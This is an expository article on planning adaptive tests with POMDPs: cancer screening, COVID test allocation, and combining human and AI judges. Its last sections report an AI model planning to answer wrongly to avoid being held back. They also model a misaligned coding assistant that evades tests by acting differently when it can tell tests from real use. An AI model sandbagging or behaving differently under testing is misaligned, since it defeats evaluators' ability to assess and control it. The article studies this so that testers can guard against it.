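Since ρ appears in the denominator of the running time's exponent, that exponent is at least proportional to n × log(H/ε). The guaranteed running time is therefore exponential in the number of hypotheses, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 hypotheses, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula for the window length gives at least 968 steps. The process has only 20, so the algorithm has to keep the full history and is no better than an exhaustive search over histories.

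Every test in the catalogue must meet the condition, so one poor test voids the guarantee. A test that is positive for one disease and negative for the other 99 has a ρ of only 1/99, because after a negative result the decoder must divide its guesses among 99 diseases. Removing the test might restore the guarantee but also eliminate the cheapest way to confirm that disease.

A tester can raise the limit by using tests with more outcomes or by running several tests as one batch. Seven two-outcome tests have 128 possible combinations of results, so the limit no longer rules out a large ρ for 100 hypotheses. But the batch must then come close to identifying the hypothesis by itself, and the tester can no longer use the result of one test in the batch to choose the next. If such a batch exists and is cheap, the tester has little need for a planner.

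## POMDP testing policies in use and the assumptions they rest on

Researchers have computed policies for real testing problems, especially in cancer screening, despite the lack of a general guarantee. These policies usually outperform fixed schedules, but almost always in simulations based on the same assumptions as the planner. The two most important assumptions are that the tester knows the probabilities in the model and that the thing being tested does not react to the test.

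### Breast cancer screening

Ayer, Alagoz and Stout (2012), in *A POMDP Approach to Personalize Mammography Screening Decisions*, asked when each woman should have a mammogram, given her risk and earlier results. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli (2020), in *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, rebuilt the model with parameters taken mostly from public statistics. Every six months from age 40 to 100, a woman in the model either has a mammogram or waits. She may have no cancer, cancer in situ (not spread into the surrounding tissue) or invasive cancer. Self-examination gives a weak signal between mammograms. A positive mammogram leads to a biopsy, which the model treats as always correct, and a woman with cancer then starts treatment. The aim is to maximize her quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year of full health as 1 and a year in worse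 health as less.

At age 40, a mammogram detects 72% of cancers and wrongly flags 11% of healthy women. An average woman of that age has a 0.95% chance of an undetected cancer. A positive result raises this only to 5.9%, so about 16 of every 17 positives are false alarms. The model subtracts half a day of life for a negative result, two weeks for a correct positive and four weeks for a false alarm, or 3.6 days per mammogram on average. About one mammogram in 146 finds a cancer, so each detection must be worth roughly 530 days of life to outweigh the average loss from testing.

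Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli compared four policies for an average woman, and also computed an upper limit that no policy can exceed:

| Policy | Expected QALYs from age 40 |
|---|---|
| American Cancer Society: yearly from 45 to 54, then every two years | 41.14 |
| US Preventive Services Task Force: every two years from 50 to 74 | 41.15 |
| QMDP | 41.56 |
| Dynamic programming on a grid of beliefs | 41.72 |
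| Upper limit | 41.77 |

The grid policy gains 0.57 QALYs, or about seven months, over the better guideline, and no policy could add more than about 20 days to that. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli's computation took about 35 minutes, while Ayer and colleagues' exact solution took 56 hours.

The gain in the table is uncertain. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli call their parameters ballpark estimates. They assume, for example, that treatment restores half of the life expectancy a woman would lose to an undiagnosed cancer. *A Mathematical Model to Optimize Breast Cancer Screening Policy*, a conference abstract on a similar POMDP, reports a gain of 0.5 QALYs for a 40-year-old with a 10% risk of cancer in situ, and over 1 QALY at a risk of 30%. These women are at far higher risk than average, so a gain of 0.57 QALYs for an average woman looks too large.

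The comparison may also favour the POMDP policy. In the model, only a mammogram can lead to treatment. If the simulated guidelines follow the calendar alone, a woman who finds a lump must wait for her next scheduled mammogram, while the POMDP policy can order one at once. Real doctors would not make her wait, and women find many cancers themselves. According to *Risk-based breast cancer follow-up stratified by age*, Dutch women who have had breast cancer detect half of all recurrences between follow-up visits.

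The best schedule also depends on the goal. *A multi-objective constrained POMDP model for breast cancer screening* (2022) limits each woman's lifetime screening budget. With a limit of $850, a sample patient at average risk gets three mammograms whatever the goal. A sample patient at high risk always has her first mammogram at 40, but her second comes at 57 if the goal is to minimize her risk of dying of breast cancer and at 64 if it is to maximize QALYs. She also has half as many mammograms in total under the QALY goal.

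### Lung cancer screening

Toumazis, Alagoz and colleagues (2021), in *A risk-based framework for assessing real-time lung cancer screening eligibility*, built a POMDP called ENGAGE for people who smoke or used to smoke. It takes account of a person's life expectancy and earlier scans. In their comparison with the Task Force's 2013 guideline, the tool screened more people but scanned each of them less often:

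| | ENGAGE | 2013 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers and former smokers screened | 78% | 61% |
| Scans per person | 10.43 | 12.07 |
| Reduction in lung cancer deaths | 19% | 15% |
| Scans per death avoided | 696 | 819 |

The Task Force has since widened its guideline, and the 2021 version recommends yearly scans from age 50 to 80 for anyone who has smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and either still smokes or quit within the past 15 years. The advantage over current advice is therefore probably smaller.

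ENGAGE treats the rates at which hidden tumours appear and grow as known, although they come from simulations and may be wrong. *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* replaces each set of rates with a range around the original estimate and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case, so it plans against a continuous range of models instead of a short list. Each year from age 50, a heavy smoker either has a scan or waits, and the only signal without a scan is coughing up blood. The paper compares the robust policy with ENGAGE's in 300 randomly altered versions of the disease model. The robust policy gained about 0.039 QALYs (14 days) per woman and 0.049 (18 days) per man.

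Robustness does not seem to be the main reason for this gain. The gain was just as large when the altered versions were almost identical to the original model, at 0.040 for women and 0.048 for men. No policy can beat a model's optimal policy in that model, so the baseline policy was probably not optimal, perhaps because the point-based solver computed it only approximately. For men, the gain did not rise consistently as the alterations became larger. For women, it rose to 0.058 in the most extreme case, and that increase could be due to robustness.

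The method measures the distance between two sets of probabilities by adding up their absolute differences, which can never exceed 2. The radius that worked best was 1.70, and a planner with that radius prepares for almost any course of the disease that the model allows.

The figures for deaths are also hard to reconcile with the gain in QALYs. Among 100,000 women with moderate alterations, the robust policy led to 10 fewer lung cancer deaths (3,322 instead of 3,332) and 81 more false positives. A gain of 0.039 QALYs per woman would add up to about 3,900 QALYs, or 390 per death avoided, far more than a human lifetime. Most of the gain must therefore have another source, probably the lump sum of life-years that the model adds at diagnosis. Among men, the policy led to 12 fewer deaths and 5,667 more false positives.

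*Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* also describes work by Petousis and colleagues (2019), who estimated a POMDP from the records of a large randomized trial of lung screening. Their policies reduced false positives while still detecting cancers well. This evidence is closer to real patients, but it comes from an existing trial's records rather than a new trial of the policies.

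No health service appears to have adopted any of these policies. The American guidelines still use age and smoking history. CISNET's *ENGAGE*, an entry in the US National Cancer Institute's register of cancer models, presents the tool as a modelling framework, and CDAS's *Development and validation of risk prediction models for lung cancer* (2024) describes a project to add risk factors other than smoking. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli write that medicine has few successful POMDP applications because it is difficult to choose the objective, estimate the parameters and solve the model. Solving the model has become much easier since 2012, so the objective and the parameters are now the larger obstacles.

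### Sharing out COVID-19 tests

Liang and Yadav (2021), in *Let the DOCTOR Decide Whom to Test*, applied a POMDP to a city. A health authority has 500 test kits a day to divide between hospital patients with symptoms, who are more likely to be infected, and random members of the public, some of whom are spreading the virus without symptoms. Each day it uses the results to decide how to divide the next day's kits.

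The hidden state is the number of people in each of six groups: susceptible, exposed but not yet infectious, infectious without symptoms, infectious with symptoms, in hospital or quarantine, and recovered or dead. For a city of 89,000 there are about 5 × 10²² possible states, so Liang and Yadav used POMCP, which needs only a simulator. They modelled Santiago in Panama, starting from the country's infection figures for 2 September 2020. The simulated tests detected 90% of infections and wrongly flagged 1% of uninfected people.

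They compared the DOCTOR policy with four simple strategies: using all kits on people with symptoms, using all for random testing, splitting them evenly between the two, and dividing them randomly each day. About 570 people were infectious at the start. After 30 days, 136 were infectious under DOCTOR, about 40% fewer than under random testing of the public, the next best strategy. Testing only people with symptoms, which had been Panama's main approach, left about six and a half times as many infected as DOCTOR did.

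With 300 kits a day, DOCTOR's policy reduced the share given to people with symptoms from 65% on the first day to about 20% on the last day of the month. Liang and Yadav suggest that governments without the computing power to run DOCTOR could follow the same pattern by hand, moving kits to random testing as cases with symptoms decline.

None of the four comparison strategies follows that pattern, since none responds to test results. The experiment therefore shows that adapting helps, but not that a planner does better than the simple rule of thumb. The search was also shallow, since there are 501 ways to divide 500 kits and POMCP ran only 1,024 simulations before each decision, or about two per option. The 40% refers to people infectious on day 30, not to everyone infected during the month.

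The advantage over the best simple strategy depended on the state of the epidemic and the supply of kits:

| Setting varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People each case infects at the start of an epidemic | 1: 28% | 2: about 40% | 5: 11% |
| Test kits per day | 300: 17% | 500: 39% | 800: 28% |

Planning helps less at the extremes because either one simple strategy is nearly as good or the epidemic spreads too fast for any strategy to contain. All of these results come from the same epidemic model that the planner used. Liang and Yadav present DOCTOR as a proof of concept and do not report that any government used it.

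### Learning the probabilities while testing

The screening models take their probabilities from disease registries and trials, but a factory with its own set of tests may have to learn them from the parts it tests. The bolt manufacturer in Chen and Al Kontar has to learn how often each complete pattern of results occurs across all nine tests. It already knows the cost of shipping or scrapping a bolt with each pattern, so once it knew these frequencies, dynamic programming would find the best policy.

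Routine testing distorts these patterns in the data, because earlier results determine which tests the manufacturer skips. Suppose the manufacturer runs an expensive ultrasonic test only on bolts that fail a cheap dye test. One bolt in ten fails the dye test, and half of those have an internal flaw, as do 5% of the rest. The true rate of internal flaws is 9.5%, but the rate among bolts with ultrasonic records would be 50%. The manufacturer would also never learn the 5% figure, which it needs to decide whether skipping the test is safe.

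The manufacturer does not learn from its decisions either, because shipping a bolt after two tests does not show whether the other seven would have led to its rejection. Chen and Al Kontar give the example of gout, where a patient may recover in a week or two whatever the treatment, so the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was right.

The proof of the T^(2/3) growth in extra cost uses a single error-free test. A wrong decision about a part costs 1 and the test costs 0.75. Parts are faulty with probability 0.505 or 0.495, and the factory does not know which. Guessing costs about 0.5 per part, so testing is never worthwhile for the part itself, but only tests can show whether "faulty" or "good" is the better guess.

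Suppose a million parts pass through the factory. The worse guess costs 0.01 more per part than the better one, or 10,000 more in total. Each test costs about 0.255 more than the better guess, so if the factory tests the first 4,000 parts and then follows the majority result, testing adds about 1,020. The majority result still favors the worse guess 26% of the time, which adds about 2,630 on average. The total of about 3,650 is close to the lowest possible for a plan of this kind. If the factory learned each part's condition for free after guessing, the extra cost would be only about 50.

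In general, if the two fault rates differ by ε, the factory needs about 1/ε² tests to tell them apart, while ignoring the difference loses up to ε per part. Over T parts, the number of tests and the maximum total loss are both about T^(2/3) when ε is T^(−1/3).

A simple method matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The manufacturer runs every test on the first N bolts, estimates the frequency of each pattern, computes the best policy for those estimates and uses it for the remaining bolts. Chen and Al Kontar set N to K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where K is the number of patterns that can occur and T is the number of bolts. With 1,000 patterns and a million bolts, N is 100,000. If all nine tests had ten grades and every combination were possible, K would be a billion and N would be ten million, more than the total number of bolts. The method therefore works only if the test results are related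 closely enough that few patterns occur.

Learning is faster if the reward does not depend on the missing results, and the extra cost can then grow with the square root of T. Chen and Al Kontar's example is a network of environmental sensors that the operator values only for the information they provide, minus their running costs. Both results assume that subjects keep coming from the same distribution, so if a new steel supplier changes the bolts, the manufacturer has to start exploring again.

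### Cheap AI judgements and costly human checks

Unknown error rates are a particular problem when the test is an AI system's judgement. For example, a company may want to know how often its chatbot breaks a safety policy. People can judge each response correctly, but a language model can judge thousands at much lower cost, with some errors. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cheapest way to combine human and AI judgements while limiting both kinds of wrong conclusion.

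The tester must decide between two possible rates, p₀ and p₁. For each response, the tester can ask the AI judge, ask a person, or ask the AI judge first and then decide whether a person should check.

Suppose the violation rate is either 5% or 10%. The AI judge flags 90% of violations and 10% of acceptable responses, so it flags 14% of all responses at the lower rate and 18% at the higher one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence again measures how much evidence each source gives. If the true rate is 10%, a human label on a random response gives 0.021 units of evidence and an AI judgement gives 0.006. A human label on a flagged response gives 0.068 units, because the response is a violation with probability 0.32 under the lower rate and 0.50 under the higher one. A human label on a response the judge has cleared gives only 0.003, because that response is almost certainly acceptable under either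 rate.

The table gives the approximate cost of raising the odds by a factor of 20, assuming each AI judgement costs 1 and the responses are free.

| Price of a human check | People only | AI only | AI, with people checking flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 485 | 191 |
| 5 | 725 | 485 | 308 |
| 10 | 1,450 | 485 | 454 |
| 20 | 2,901 | 485 | 746 |

Ham and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Their policy, SCALE, is nearly the same as using only people when human checks are cheap, and as using only AI when human checks are very expensive. It saves the most in between, up to 36% compared with the cheaper of those two options in simulations that varied the price of human checks, and up to 39% in simulations that tightened the error limits.

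SCALE extends Wald's sequential test by also choosing the source of each new piece of evidence, based on how much information the source gives per unit of cost. The choice can change during the test because the most useful evidence depends on which rate currently looks more likely. The tester has to buy a fixed pool of responses in advance, so the pool can run out before the odds reach either of Wald's stopping limits, in which case SCALE uses a backup test. Ham and colleagues prove that the error limits hold for any sample size and that, as the allowed error rates approach zero, no valid policy has a noticeably lower cost.

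All of this depends on knowing how often the AI judge is wrong. Suppose the AI judge in the example flags 15% of acceptable responses instead of 10%. If the true violation rate is 5%, it would flag 18.75% of responses. A tester relying on AI alone would expect it to flag 14% if the violation rate were 5% and 18% if it were 10%, and so would become increasingly confident that the rate is 10%. Such errors are plausible, since Ham and colleagues cite studies in which apologetic or wordy phrasing changed AI judges' safety verdicts, and variable names and misleading comments affected their verdicts on code.

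Ham and colleagues therefore add a pilot in which people and the AI judge label the same responses. The tester uses the pilot to estimate the AI judge's error rates and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. The pilot resembles the bolt manufacturer's initial period of full testing. If it is informative enough, the main test costs about the same as it would if the tester already knew the error rates. The pilot adds to the total cost, and its estimates can become outdated when the company changes its chatbot or its AI judge.

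### Subjects that react to the test

A POMDP gives every test a fixed probability of each outcome in each hidden state. This assumption can fail if the subject can distinguish a test from ordinary use, which a bolt or an already written chatbot response cannot do. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched temporarily to a low-emission mode, so more tests of the same kind would only have made the cars look more reliably clean. Morton and colleagues' model of product testing has the same weakness, because it assumes that hazardous events occur at the same rate in testing and in use.

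*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers of advanced AI systems should expect this problem even when no developer has built it in. In one case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a test in which good answers about biology would supposedly prevent its release. Its written reasoning included a plan to answer some questions wrongly. It then wrote that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers.

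Their simple model has a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests. If no test turns up insecure code, the company releases the assistant for 10,000 uses. The assistant is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always tries to write secure code, or misaligned, in which case it gains 1 for each piece of insecure code after release. It gains nothing from secure code or from being held back. The outcome depends on how a misaligned assistant behaves:

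| A misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Insecure outputs if released | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 1 in 23,000 | 100 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Cannot tell tests from use, and picks the most profitable rate | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Can always tell tests from use | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

In the middle row, the assistant picks the rate p that maximizes (1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p, the chance of passing multiplied by the gain after release. The best rate is 1/1,001, or 1/10,001 if the company runs 10,000 tests. The assistant passes 37% of the time in both cases, but with 10,000 tests it then writes about one piece of insecure code instead of ten. More tests therefore reduce the damage but don't make a misaligned assistant easier to catch.

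A POMDP can represent any one row of the table, because its hidden state can include a fixed type of behaviour. It cannot represent an assistant that responds to the testing policy, for example by lowering its rate when the company adds tests. With such an assistant, the company's best policy and the assistant's best behaviour depend on each other, so the problem becomes a game.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If each secure output is worth at least a thousandth as much to the assistant as an insecure one, its best policy is never to write insecure code, because writing it would risk losing 10,000 uses that already have some value. The model can also be too optimistic. If 1% of real uses contain a clear sign that they are real, and no test contains one, the assistant can write insecure code only when it sees the sign. It then passes every test, however many the company runs,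 and writes about 100 pieces of insecure code after release. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that the company may mistake deliberate flaws for honest errors, and they warn against treating results from such a simple model as facts about real systems.

Many tested things, such as tumours, do not reason in this way about the consequences of a test. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the AI systems of early 2025 did not score particularly well on benchmarks of whether a model understands its own situation, and that the known cases of deception by AI came from simulated settings. Some researchers conclude that testers should wait for stronger evidence before redesigning their tests. Kovařík and colleagues reply that testers might not notice such behaviour when it first appears, and that better methods will take time to develop. AI has also advanced quickly since early 2025.

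They also argue that a subject can defeat a test without reasoning. In one experiment, researchers tried to keep the replication rates of evolving digital organisms low by checking them during particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in the test episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Selection alone can have this effect, so a tester who repeatedly keeps only the subjects that pass a test may end up with subjects that are good only at the test.
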